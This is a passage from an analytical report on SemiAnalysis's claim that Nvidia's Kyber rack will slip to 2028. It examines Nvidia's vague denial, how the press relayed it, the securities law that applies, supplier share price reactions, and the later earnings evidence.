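| What 576,000 dies would fill | Four-die Kyber | Two-die Kyber | Two-die Oberon |
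|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| GPU packages | 144,000 | 288,000 | 288,000 |
| Memory stacks | 2.3 million | 2.3 million | 2.3 million |
| NVLink switch chips | 72,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |
| Vera CPUs | 72,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Moving to eight memory stacks per package would not necessarily reduce the demand for memory. As the memory row shows, Nvidia would use half as many stacks in each package but make twice as many packages. It might even have more dies to sell, because every four-die package that warped would have wasted four good dies and up to 16 memory stacks.

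The smaller packages need twice as many switch chips and CPUs for the same number of dies, and a shortage of either could limit sales. Shilov noted that customers might also spend more, since they would need to buy more systems to get the same number of dies. A customer that had prepared 600 kilowatts for one Kyber rack could probably power four two-die Oberon racks instead, with the same 576 dies in total. But it would have to find floor space for three more racks and connect the four over the slower network.

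## What did Nvidia deny?

On 6 July 2026, an Nvidia spokesperson told Bloomberg and Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact." The spokesperson did not mention Kyber, its midplane or a date. Nine days later, Jensen Huang called reports of a delay "not true", but he was talking about Vera Rubin, the platform Nvidia was about to ship in 2026. Some coverage combined the two answers, which made it look as if Huang had denied the Kyber delay.

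### What "our roadmap is intact" could mean

Tom's Hardware asked Nvidia follow-up questions but got no further details. It could not tell whether Nvidia meant the original roadmap, with the hardware and delivery dates already announced, or a newer version with some of those changed. In its 15 July article, Tom's Hardware leaned towards a third possibility, that Nvidia would still offer the products on its roadmap but perhaps not on the announced dates.

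The table shows which of SemiAnalysis's claims Nvidia would be contradicting in each case.

| SemiAnalysis's claim | Original products on the original dates | Original products, possibly later | A roadmap Nvidia had already revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber will come in 2028 | Yes | No | No |
| The midplane is hard to manufacture | No | No | No |
| Nvidia has cancelled NVL72x2 | No | No | No |
| NVL576 will be late or scarce | Unclear, as Nvidia gave no date | No | No |
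| Nvidia has cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia has no proven way to join more than 72 Rubin Ultra GPUs | Yes, if Kyber arrives in 2027 | No | No |

Of the three things SemiAnalysis first reported in July, Nvidia's denial could contradict only the length of the Kyber delay. The claims about the midplane and NVL72x2 could be true whichever meaning Nvidia intended. The midplane could be hard to make and still arrive on time. NVL72x2 was never on Nvidia's public roadmap, so cancelling it wouldn't change the roadmap.

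Even that depends on which roadmap counts as the original, because Nvidia gave a date for Kyber in 2025 but not in its technical post of March 2026. A Kyber rack that shipped in 2028 would be later than Nvidia said in 2025 but consistent with the 2026 post.

The reports about the chip make it unlikely that Nvidia meant the original products in every detail. If SemiAnalysis and Ctee were right about the switch to two dies per package, then by 6 July Nvidia had already dropped the Rubin Ultra design it announced in 2025. It could still call its roadmap intact if it meant the order of its generations (Rubin, Rubin Ultra, Feynman), or a version of the roadmap that already included the smaller chip.

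If Kyber was on time, the spokesperson could have said so in a few more words. Nvidia has sometimes responded to reports much more directly. When the news site SemiAccurate reported that Nvidia was negotiating to buy a large PC manufacturer, a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware, "The media report is false," and added that Nvidia was not in talks with any PC maker. In August 2024, Nvidia would not comment on "rumors" of engineering problems with Blackwell but told reporters that production was "on track to ramp in the second half", according to Fortune (2024).

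The comparison is weak evidence at best. Nvidia knows whether it is negotiating to buy a company, but nobody can be sure of a delivery date more than a year away. Nvidia may also avoid confirming dates on principle, because if it confirmed them whenever a rumour was false, people would assume that any rumour it didn't answer was true.

Nvidia's vague answer is weak evidence about whether Kyber is late. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a reader thought a delay was 50% likely before Nvidia responded, and expected a vague answer 80% of the time if Kyber was late and 50% of the time if it was not. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a delay rises to about 62% (0.40 ÷ 0.65). If Nvidia was equally likely to be vague in both cases, the chance would stay at 50%. The answer would be evidence against a delay only if Nvidia was more likely to be vague when Kyber was on time than when it was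 late.

### How the press reported it

Tom's Hardware concluded on 15 July that Nvidia had neither confirmed nor denied the Kyber report, but most other outlets called Nvidia's statement a denial. The Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES did so in the headline of Tu's article and again three days later, when Li (2026) wrote in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* that Nvidia had denied the delay and described its roadmap as "unchanged".

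The change from "intact" to "unchanged" may have come from translation. The Chinese financial news agency Cailian (财联社) used 保持不变 ("remains unchanged") in the headline of *英伟达回应AI服务器架构延后的报道* (2026), although it wrote only that Nvidia had "responded". In Taiwan, TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026) used the similar 不變 and called the response a denial. A roadmap with later dates would not be unchanged, but it could still be intact because every product would still be on it.

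Other writers added details that Nvidia is not known to have given. The brokerage XTB's market commentary *Delays at Nvidia* (2026) reported that Nvidia had assured Bloomberg that Kyber's development was going to plan, but accounts that quote the spokesperson directly include only the one sentence. XTB also said SemiAnalysis had reported a delay of up to about 12 months, but SemiAnalysis had written more than 12.

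The date came from an investment article, Webull's *The Market Cap for Jensen Huang's Nvidia Climbs Past $5 Trillion*. It reported that Nvidia had told Yahoo Finance the roadmap for Kyber was still "intact", and added that this "would put its launch window in the second half of 2027". Only "intact" is quoted from Nvidia, and the date is the writer's inference. AllMind AI, apparently summarizing the same article, then wrote that Nvidia was "reaffirming" a launch in the second half of 2027.

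The harshest language came from Jordan Klein, an analyst on the trading desk of the Japanese bank Mizuho, not from Nvidia. According to Zhitong Finance's *"The roadmap is intact!" NVIDIA quickly refutes rumors of delays* (2026), he dismissed the report as a "publicity stunt" and called such reports "pure noise". The headline attributes the "publicity stunt" view to Wall Street, but the article cites only Klein. XTB also mentions analysts using the word "noise", so that quote is probably close to what Klein said. "Publicity stunt" may be a translation back from Chinese, and the original may have been milder.

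Klein argued that investors had often seen reports of Nvidia products slipping because of manufacturing problems. That is a reason not to sell the shares, but it does not show that this report was wrong. Zhitong Finance also quotes Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, who warned against reading too much into the rumours because Nvidia had solved such problems before. Neither offered evidence that Kyber was on time.

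### Huang's answer about Vera Rubin

The reports that Huang called "not true" were about a different product, Vera Rubin. On 14 July, John Vinh, an analyst at the American investment bank KeyBanc, wrote that Vera Rubin could be slightly late. According to Webull's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Dismisses Vera Rubin Hardware Delay Report*, Vinh blamed a heat problem that came up while SK Hynix was trying to qualify its HBM4 memory, which has to pass Nvidia's tests before Nvidia can use it. HBM4 is the stacked memory inside each Rubin package. The problem involved the heat lid, a metal cover that carries heat away from the chips.

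Vinh did not expect much financial damage, because Nvidia could sell more Blackwell Ultra GPUs in the meantime. In April, Vinh had already cut an estimate of Nvidia's 2026 Rubin production from about 2 million GPUs to 1.5 million because SK Hynix and Micron were behind with HBM4, according to GMT8 Press' *KeyBanc* (2026).

The Motley Fool's *Jensen Huang Denied Delay Reports for Nvidia's Vera Rubin AI Systems* names SemiAnalysis as a second source of the reports and adds a third problem, in manufacturing networking components. It does not say which firm raised which problem. SemiAnalysis had been optimistic about the 2026 Rubin systems on 30 June, and Webull's article mentions the firm only in connection with Kyber. "Networking components" could therefore refer loosely to Kyber's midplane or to the optical switches for NVL576, neither of which is part of the 2026 product.

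Huang told journalists on 15 July, at an event in Tokyo about Japan's plans for AI, that the reports were "not true", according to Bloomberg's reporting, as relayed by Tom's Hardware. He continued, "Vera Rubin is already in production. Giant amounts of production incoming." He did not mention Kyber, though Tom's Hardware noted that he may not have been asked about it.

Huang was much more direct than the spokesperson, but his answer is compatible with most of what Vinh wrote. In January he had already said Rubin was in production, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026), so repeating it in July did not show whether the schedule had slipped since. His word "giant" also fits either of Vinh's production estimates, since at 72 GPUs per rack, 2 million GPUs would fill about 27,800 racks and 1.5 million would fill about 20,800.

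Huang gave no delivery dates in Tokyo. At the end of May, Nvidia had announced that production shipments would begin in the fall, and shipments were starting in August. That supports Huang on when shipments would begin, but not on how many racks Nvidia would deliver by the end of the year.

The two products were easy to confuse because some articles call the Rubin Ultra platform "Vera Rubin Ultra". Tom's Hardware put Huang's promise and the spokesperson's sentence in the same headline, although the article treated them separately. Webull's article moved from Huang's answer to SemiAnalysis's claims about Kyber without noting that Huang had not addressed them.

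### What US law requires

US securities law generally does not require a company to answer a rumour it did not start. The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), prohibits false statements about material facts, meaning facts that would matter to a reasonable investor. It also prohibits half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they leave something out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that complete silence does not violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements, even when the missing information is important.

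A company that does answer has to be truthful. Between 1977 and 1978, the manufacturer Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, and then announced a merger. Shareholders who had sold before the announcement sued. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that such denials can be illegal if the information is material, and noted that "no comment" generally has the same legal effect as silence. The court said that whether a possible event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would affect the company.

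In 2022, Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors by reporting strong growth in gaming sales without saying how much of the growth came from cryptocurrency miners. Nvidia neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Nasdaq, where Nvidia's shares trade, sets a higher standard. Its listing rules require companies to disclose material information promptly except in unusual circumstances, and under its guidance, they may need to deny false rumours that move their shares. But a company can often delay disclosure if publishing would harm its business and it can keep the information confidential.

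Nvidia can also tell customers about a new delivery date without telling the public. The SEC's Regulation FD stops companies from giving material information only to some investors and analysts, but it does not normally cover ordinary business conversations with customers and suppliers, who may also have signed confidentiality agreements. A cloud company or a circuit-board maker could therefore have known in July whether Kyber was late without Nvidia's shareholders knowing.

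The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives forecasts extra protection. Investors usually cannot win damages over a forward-looking statement if it came with meaningful warnings, or if they cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. That is why Nvidia's press releases about future products carry long risk notices. A one-line reply to a journalist has no such notice, but investors would still have to prove that Nvidia knew the forecast was wrong.

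*Wochos v. Tesla* (2021) shows how broad this protection can be. In 2017, Tesla told investors it was "on track" to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, but it missed the target by a wide margin. The federal appeals court that covers California, where Nvidia has its headquarters, treated the statements as forward-looking and upheld the dismissal of the case. A court might well treat "our roadmap is intact" the same way, since a roadmap is a plan. It could also find the sentence too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

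The protection does not cover false statements about the present. If Nvidia's managers had already moved Kyber to 2028 and the spokesperson meant that the 2027 date still stood, the sentence would have been false when Nvidia issued it. Nvidia therefore had a legal reason to make sure the sentence was true in at least one reasonable sense, but much less reason to explain which sense it meant.

Quarterly and annual reports follow stricter rules, because companies must describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their results. A Kyber delay might not meet that test. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to make up the gap by selling more Oberon racks, and if Nvidia's managers expected the same, they could conclude that the delay would not materially change revenue.

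## How did suppliers and share prices react?

Shares in Asian makers of circuit boards and their materials fell sharply on Monday 6 July, the first trading day after SemiAnalysis's report. Several lost about a tenth of their value. Nvidia's shares barely moved before or after its statement. Investors seem to have thought that a Kyber delay would hurt its board suppliers much more than Nvidia, but share prices are poor evidence of whether Kyber was late.

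### Share prices on 6 July

SemiAnalysis posted its thread before the Taiwanese market opened. The table's closing prices for Taiwan come from 鉅亨網's *〈台股盤後〉闖關4萬7失利 載板與PCB成重災區 跌224點痛失5日線* (2026). The figures for Japan, South Korea and Hong Kong are Bloomberg's, as reported by Quartz. Wallstreetcn describes these as intraday falls, so the closing prices may have been higher. The ITEQ figure is also intraday and comes from 理財周刊's *輝達新產品難產，台光電跌停引爆PCB大逃殺* (2026).

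| Company | Market | Main business | Change | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingboard Laminates | Hong Kong | Laminates | −18% | During the day |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | South Korea | Chip substrates, capacitors | −11% | During the day |
| Ibiden | Japan | Chip substrates | −10% | During the day |
| ITEQ | Taiwan | Laminates | Nearly −10% | During the day |
| Elite Material | Taiwan | Laminates | −9.95% | Close |
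| Nan Ya PCB | Taiwan | Chip substrates | −9.28% | Close |
| Kinsus | Taiwan | Chip substrates | −8.40% | Close |
| Gold Circuit | Taiwan | Circuit boards | −6.13% | Close |
| Zhen Ding | Taiwan | Circuit boards | −5.55% | Close |
| Unimicron | Taiwan | Chip substrates, circuit boards | −5.17% | Close |
| Delta Electronics | Taiwan | Power equipment | −3.86% | Close |
| TSMC | Taiwan | Chip manufacturing | +0.61% | Close |
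| Foxconn (Hon Hai) | Taiwan | Server assembly | +0.62% | Close |

Elite Material might have fallen further if Taiwan's exchange did not limit daily share price moves to 10%. Its fall accounted for 66 of the 224 points that Taiwan's main index lost. That index fell by only 0.5%, and Hong Kong's rose by more than 1%. Investors treated the report as bad news for board suppliers rather than for AI hardware in general.

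Investors do not seem to have distinguished much between kinds of board, however. Ibiden, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus mainly make substrates, the small, finely layered boards at the base of chip packages. Nvidia needs substrates whichever rack it uses, so a problem with the midplane should not reduce its orders for them. The switch to a two-die Rubin Ultra could reduce those orders, because a smaller package needs a smaller substrate, but SemiAnalysis had already reported the switch on 30 June.

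### Profit-taking

Many of these shares had already risen sharply. Before that Monday, Samsung Electro-Mechanics had gained more than 600% since the start of the year and Kingboard Laminates more than 470%. Even after an 11% fall, Samsung Electro-Mechanics shares were worth over six times their price at the start of the year.

Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, told Bloomberg that the weakness came mostly from investors taking profits and moving money between sectors. 凤凰网's *亚洲科技股全线杀跌，原因找到了* (2026) reports two more reasons from Tan: some investors were waiting for US markets to reopen after the 4 July holiday, and the memory maker SK Hynix was about to list shares in the United States, which could draw money away from other companies. An MSCI index of the sector had already dropped 8.5% in two weeks.

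The report probably gave investors a reason to sell board makers' shares, which they already considered expensive. Profit-taking can explain why the shares fell so far, but not why they fell that morning while most of the market held up.

SemiAnalysis's reputation may have added to the reaction. The magazine 理財周刊 counted this as the firm's third report in about a month to hit Taiwanese suppliers before the market opened. Shares in the American memory maker Micron fell 13% after SemiAnalysis reported in early June that Nvidia was halving the capacity of a type of memory module in Vera Rubin. Shares in optical companies fell after its mid-June report on co-packaged optics. The magazine complained that Taiwanese investors had no time to digest such reports, but thought SemiAnalysis's record made the reports hard to ignore.

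Share prices fell again on 7 July. Taiwan's index lost another 2.3%, based on the next day's figures in 三立新聞網's *PCB兩樣情！雙雄狂飆亮燈領軍勁揚 「這5檔」卻沒力跟不上腳步*. But Morningstar's *Global AI Stocks Tumble as Samsung Electronics Results Prompt Tech Pullback* (2026) attributes that day's worldwide fall to Samsung's results, so it can't simply be counted as part of the reaction to Kyber.

### Nvidia's own shares

Nvidia issued its statement around midday New York time on 6 July. The table compares Nvidia's share price before and after the statement with the last close before the report.

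| Time | Share price | Change since the last close before the report |
|---|---|---|
| Last close before the report | $194.83 | |
| Open, 6 July | $194.42 | −0.2% |
| Close, 6 July | About $195.50 | +0.4% |
| Before the open, 7 July | $191.34 | −1.8% |
| Close, 10 July | $210.96 | +8.3% |

The 6 July opening price and 10 July closing price come from AllMind AI. The 6 July closing price is calculated from 이데일리's *[TODAY엔비디아]딥시크, 자체 AI 칩 개발 착수에 의존도 낮추기 우려…개장전 2%↓* (2026), which reports that $191.34 was 2.15% below that close.

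The statement did not produce an obvious rally. Nazareth reports in *Tech giants drive US stock gains in AI trade revival* that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, gained 1.3% on 6 July, more than Nvidia did. But Nvidia had lost so little that it had almost nothing to recover. 이데일리 attributes the fall the next morning to a Reuters report that DeepSeek was developing its own AI chip. Most of the 8% gain came later in the week, too late to attribute to Monday's one-sentence statement.

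### Suppliers that would lose or gain

Jefferies estimated in a June note how much suppliers would lose if Kyber was late. The forecasts cover circuit boards and laminates for AI servers, fast network switches and optical converters. The estimated loss for 2027 assumes that Kyber misses that year, and the estimated loss for 2028 assumes that it also misses 2028 or never arrives.

| Market | Original forecast | Reduction | Lost sales | Remaining sales |
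|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards, 2027 | $25 billion | 5% | $1.3 billion | $23.8 billion |
| Laminates, 2027 | $12 billion | 8% | $1.0 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Circuit boards, 2028 | $41 billion | 11% | $4.5 billion | $36.5 billion |
| Laminates, 2028 | $21 billion | 16% | $3.4 billion | $17.6 billion |

Jefferies expected 2026 sales of $12 billion for boards and $5 billion for laminates, so even without Kyber both markets would roughly double in 2027. A one-year reduction of 5 to 8% seems too small to justify a 10% fall in share prices, which reflect many years of expected profits. But that reduction is an average, and a company that had counted on supplying the midplane or its laminate could lose much more. Elite Material was exposed because in March it was the only supplier qualified to provide M9 laminate.

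Bank of America thought investors had overreacted. 龙 reports in *美银回应“英伟达Kyber机架延迟”* that the bank's analysts considered the technical concerns reasonable but saw the lower share prices as a better chance to buy. They expected high-end laminates and substrates to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027, which should help a supplier that loses Kyber orders find other customers. They also pointed out that boards, laminates and substrates make up only a few percent of an AI server's cost, so customers who want to save money would first cut back on expensive parts such as memory.

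The bank ranked substrate makers as the least vulnerable, followed by laminate makers and then board makers. It expected Nvidia to need more two-die packages, which would make up for their smaller substrates. Jefferies also preferred laminate makers to board makers, because they could pass on rising costs more easily. Bank of America thought laminate makers would benefit if board factories were slow to improve their yields. That makes sense while production continues, since every scrapped board uses up laminate, but not if Nvidia postpones the midplane.

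Suppliers told 葉 that the move to more advanced boards would continue (*輝黃失色！Kyber機櫃傳延後「4檔載板鏈」跳水 輝達緊急澄清*, 2026). Investors also expected cloud companies' custom AI chips to increase demand for these boards.

Jefferies expected makers of copper cables to gain because Nvidia would use Oberon for longer. With two-die packages, two Oberon racks are needed to replace one Kyber rack. Each replacement would need two fewer midplanes but eight more cable cartridges, which together contain about 10,000 cables. Companies that make Oberon's trays and frames would also keep their existing production lines busy, and assemblers such as Foxconn would have more racks to build.

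The effect on connector makers is less clear, because Kyber has no cable spine but each of its midplanes needs 108 large connectors. 鉅亨網 listed no cable or connector makers among the notable movers in Taiwan on 6 July, so its report gives no sign that investors rushed to buy shares in the companies likely to benefit.

### Power equipment

Kyber needs 800-volt power equipment, and SemiAnalysis had forecast in June that large shipments of it would slip to 2028. If that forecast and the reported Kyber delay are both right, the two delays overlap. Makers of 800-volt equipment would get their orders later, but producing it faster would not bring Kyber forward.

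In late July, the Taiwanese newspaper DIGITIMES gave an earlier date for the equipment. *Nvidia 800V HVDC enters production in 1Q27, Delta set for 2Q ramp* (Chen, 2026) puts the start of production in the first quarter of 2027 and Delta Electronics' increase in output in the second. This doesn't necessarily contradict SemiAnalysis's forecast, which was about large-scale use. A factory could start production in early 2027 and still not ship large volumes until 2028.

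In June, SemiAnalysis favoured the suppliers Vertiv and Legrand and was cautious about Navitas and Wolfspeed, according to Coinlive. These preferences fit its forecast, because Navitas and Wolfspeed make specialised chips suited to high-voltage power conversion, while Vertiv and Legrand also sell equipment for existing data centres.

Share prices on 6 July gave no clear signal about 800-volt power. Delta's shares fell by almost 4%, but those of six Taiwanese companies in power and analogue chips rose by about 10%, the daily limit. 鉅亨網 did not connect the rise with Kyber.

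### Data centres planned for 600-kilowatt racks

A company that prepared a building for Kyber could still use its grid connection and most of its cooling plant for Oberon racks, but it might not have enough floor space. The table shows three ways to use 60 megawatts for racks. It assumes power is proportional to the number of dies, starting from Nvidia's 2025 figure of 600 kilowatts for 576 dies.

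| Rubin Ultra rack | Power per rack | Racks for 60 MW | Current at 54 volts | Current at 800 volts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-die Kyber | 600 kW | 100 | 11,111 A | 750 A |
| Two-die Kyber | 300 kW | 200 | 5,556 A | 375 A |
| Two-die Oberon | 150 kW | 400 | 2,778 A | 188 A |

All three arrangements hold 57,600 dies. But suppose the company built a hall with room for only 100 Kyber racks and 100 power cabinets of the same size. Oberon racks in all 200 places would use only 30 megawatts, so half the available power would go unused unless the company found more space.

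The cost of changing the electrical system depends on where the 800-volt supply begins. If alternating current runs to a power cabinet beside each Kyber rack, the company can leave out the cabinets with Oberon racks, which convert alternating current to 54 volts themselves. If the company distributes 800-volt direct current throughout the building, it needs extra converters for Oberon.

Even if Kyber arrives in 2028, a building designed for 600 kilowatts per rack may have more capacity than it needs, because a two-die Kyber rack might draw only about half that. That load would still be slightly too much for the copper bar in Nvidia's newest Oberon-type rack, but 800 volts would be much less urgent. A company that has not finished its building could plan for Oberon racks first and leave room to add Kyber's power equipment later.

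### What share prices can show

Most investors who sold on 6 July relied on the same six posts as everyone else. Their selling shows that they took the report seriously, but it is not independent evidence that Nvidia had changed its schedule.

Prices before the report could be more informative, because some investors had read Jefferies' note or had contacts at suppliers. The sector fell 8.5% in roughly the two weeks after that note. But 凤凰网 also mentions rumours of excess capacity and growing competition in the week before the report, so the fall doesn't show that investors knew about Kyber.

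Even investors who believed the whole report had little reason to sell Nvidia's shares if they expected the company to sell the same number of dies in Oberon racks, so the steady share price is not evidence against a delay.

The rebound in some suppliers' shares is also hard to interpret. On 8 July, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus rose by the daily limit during trading. Nan Ya PCB did so again the next day, while many other board makers' shares struggled, according to 三立新聞網's *PCB族群成「兩極煉獄」 12檔個股有氣無力下跌！三雄強攻上漲也救不了*. Investors may have believed Nvidia's statement, or they may have agreed with Bank of America that substrate makers would do well even if Kyber was late.

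### Later prices and results

The rebound did not last. On 29 July, Nan Ya PCB, Kinsus and Unimicron all fell by the daily limit as Taiwan's index dropped more than 3%, according to 三立新聞網's *【盤中】台股跌破4萬 打回3字頭原形！PCB三雄全亮綠燈 殺聲震天*.

Later share prices are little help in judging Kyber's effect. Samsung Electro-Mechanics, for example, beat forecasts for the second quarter, but by early August its shares were more than 60% below their peak. 노 (2026) attributes the fall to fears that the AI boom had peaked, in *손실투자자 비율 76.49%···황제주 삼성전기에 무슨 일이*, an article on the Korean news site Newsway. Even if Kyber caused the whole 11% fall on 6 July and that fall never reversed, other causes must have cut the price by at least 55% on their own.

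The shares had recovered somewhat by mid-September but were still over 40% below their peak. KB Securities was then forecasting a record third-quarter operating profit of 660 billion won, up 154% from a year earlier, according to *주가 40% 빠졌는데 “지금이 저가 매수 기회” 왜?* (이, 2026). By 19 October the price had fallen to about half its peak, which Newsway attributed to doubts about whether AI spending would last.

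Laminate makers' business also looked strong. Elite Material reported record revenue for June, and a broker kept its target price of NT$7,200, 32% above the 6 July close, after the SemiAnalysis report (三立新聞網's *ABF、PCB族群遭錯殺 這5檔趕快撿回*). June's revenue came from orders placed before the report, so it doesn't show how a delay would affect sales. The Korean company Doosan was expanding capacity and supplying high-end laminate to Nvidia, but its shares fell more than 10% during a general market slump on 6 November, according to 이데일리's *AI 반도체 밸류체인株도 급락…두산·한솔테크닉스 10%대↓[특징주]* (2026).

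## What has the evidence since July shown?

Nvidia promised Kyber for the second half of 2027, so in early December 2026 the rack is not yet late. Since July, Nvidia has repeated that Rubin Ultra will come in 2027, but SemiAnalysis reported a delay only to the rack and never disputed the chip's date. Nobody mentioned Kyber on Nvidia's August earnings call. In November, as far as press accounts show, Nvidia gave a date for Rubin Ultra without saying which rack would hold it.

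### What each account predicts

Vera Rubin is a rough guide to how early the signs of a new Nvidia platform appear. In August 2025, about 12 months before shipments began, Nvidia told investors that factories were making the platform's chips. In January 2026, about seven months before shipments, Huang said the platform was in production. Shipments began in August 2026. On the same timetable, a Kyber rack that ships in the second half of 2027 would have its chips in the factory in the second half of 2026, and Nvidia would announce production between December 2026 and May 2027.

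Nvidia could therefore have little to announce yet even if Kyber were on time. But Vera Rubin went into a rack that Nvidia already sold. Kyber is new, so Nvidia has to build and test complete racks, with working midplanes, well before it ships any, though it could keep those tests confidential.

| Sign | If Kyber ships in the second half of 2027 | If Kyber slips to 2028 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
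| Rubin Ultra chip | Arrives in 2027, in Kyber and Oberon | Arrives in 2027, in Oberon | Nvidia still plans it for 2027 |
| Nvidia's sales in 2027 | Strong growth | Strong growth, with more Oberon racks | Nvidia raised its growth forecast from 70% to 75% |
| Midplane production | Starts by about mid-2027 | Probably starts later | Too early to tell; GF expected a start at the end of 2026 |
| What Nvidia tells investors | It can safely repeat the date for Kyber | It has a reason to avoid the date | No date for Kyber in the August call |
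| Kyber deliveries | Start between July and December 2027 | None before 2028 | None due yet |

The chip's schedule and Nvidia's sales can't show whether Kyber is late, because SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks if it was. Nvidia's silence is slightly more likely if Kyber is delayed, but companies also stay silent about products that are on time. Only evidence about the rack or its midplane would help much in settling the question, and very little of it is public.

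### Which reports are independent

Most of the July coverage repeats SemiAnalysis. Tom's Hardware attributed the 2028 date to the firm in its first article. TechNews took the date from CNBC, which had taken it from SemiAnalysis's thread. SemiAnalysis had stated the delay as fact and had not called 2028 the earliest date, but TechNews wrote that Kyber might slip by more than a year and would arrive in 2028 at the earliest. TechNews names no other source for the date, so the difference probably comes from retelling.

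Tu reported in DIGITIMES on 7 July that the outlet's own sources in Taiwan's supply chain expected a delay to have little effect on Nvidia's chip roadmap, its dominance of the market or global server supply chains. The headline also called the impact on Nvidia's "long-term rack upgrade" limited. A supplier could hold these views whether or not Kyber was late, and they are better evidence against cancellation than against a delay.

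Three days later, DIGITIMES said in another headline that midplane problems cast doubt on Kyber's timeline. SemiAnalysis gave the same explanation, so this may not be a separate finding.

Outside SemiAnalysis, the strongest support for a delay is still the Jefferies note of 22 June, which came before the thread. In late July, DIGITIMES reported that 800-volt power equipment would enter production in early 2027, which would be early enough for Kyber's original date. This is weak evidence against a delay, because the midplane could still be late even if the equipment is on time.

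No board maker, server manufacturer or cloud company is known to have confirmed either date. A company with a firm delivery date could largely settle the question by publishing it, but doing so would probably break a confidentiality agreement.

### The August earnings call

Nvidia's executives took questions from eight analysts on an earnings call on 26 August, seven weeks after SemiAnalysis's report. None asked about the delay, and the words "Kyber" and "NVL144" do not appear in FactSet's transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

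Rubin Ultra came up once, in the last question. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, had said that Nvidia could earn about $25 billion from each gigawatt of data centre with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo asked whether "Vera Rubin Ultra" and later products would raise that to $60 billion or $80 billion. Huang answered that the figure would be higher after Vera Rubin. He gave no date and did not mention a rack. Revenue per gigawatt could rise with either rack, so his answer is consistent with both the reported delay and Nvidia's denial.

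The only domain size anyone mentioned was 72 GPUs. Huang said that Nvidia was on its third generation of "NVLink-72" racks, and that the vast majority of the world's data centres "will just be Vera Rubin NVLink-72". He was comparing Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX, an add-on system for customers who want answers generated very quickly. His remark was about what customers would buy now, so it doesn't show that Nvidia has decided to stay with 72 GPUs in whatever replaces Vera Rubin.

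Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked which shortages were holding Nvidia back most, and suggested data-centre power, memory and chip-factory capacity as examples. Huang replied that the entire supply chain was "challenged" and did not single out any part of it. Kress had already said memory prices were rising more than expected, but neither executive mentioned circuit boards.

Kress expected supply to limit sales at least until the end of Nvidia's 2028 financial year, in January 2028. That period includes the second half of 2027, when Kyber was due. If Nvidia can sell every die it gets, it can put Rubin Ultra in whichever rack is ready and lose little revenue. Investors and Nvidia then both have less reason to bring up Kyber.

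### Vera Rubin's first quarter

The Vera Rubin launch went much as Nvidia had promised. Production shipments began in August, and the platform brought in about $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Kress had forecast in August that it would account for about 20% of data-centre revenue, and it accounted for 18.6% of $107.6 billion. Nvidia's total revenue was $115.8 billion, above its forecast of $108 billion.

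$20 billion corresponds to roughly half a gigawatt of data centres at Nvidia's figure of $40 billion per gigawatt. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that the racks were shipping to CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle's cloud business and Nebius. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Blackwell.

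These results support what Huang said in July about Vera Rubin. They also make Oberon a more credible substitute for Kyber, because they show that Nvidia and its suppliers can now build and install Oberon racks quickly. But they don't show whether Nvidia has solved any problems with Kyber's midplane, which Oberon racks do not use.

Nvidia also increased its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity from $279 billion to $390 billion in that quarter. The total does not show how much is for Rubin Ultra or for Kyber.

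### "Our roadmap is on track"

Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director. The board's chair, Harvey Jones, said on the November call that Huang had disclosed personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. The board made Kress interim chief executive and hired a recruitment firm to find a permanent one. Huang said publicly that he was willing to return, but Jones said the board did not intend to reinstate him. Nothing in these accounts connects the resignation with Kyber.

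Five days after the announcement, Nvidia published its quarterly results. In the press release, Kress said that Vera Rubin was "off to an explosive start" and that "our roadmap is on track". Her statement did not name Rubin Ultra or Kyber.

"On track" suggests a schedule more clearly than "intact", the word Nvidia's spokesperson had used in July. But Kress was addressing a different worry, that Nvidia would withdraw its forecast of 70% growth for the 2028 financial year. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that investors wanted to know whether it would, and that the shares had been falling for a week. Kress raised the forecast to 75%, and the shares rose more than 4% in late trading. According to a summary of the call by the Chinese news agency 财联社, the point about the roadmap was that the change of leadership would not affect it.

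The call was more specific than the press release. According to both the summary and Kerravala, the roadmap now has Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Both are chip platforms, so Nvidia could deliver Rubin Ultra in 2027 entirely in Oberon racks. The 2027 date therefore doesn't contradict SemiAnalysis, though a commitment to ship Kyber NVL144 in the second half of 2027 would have.

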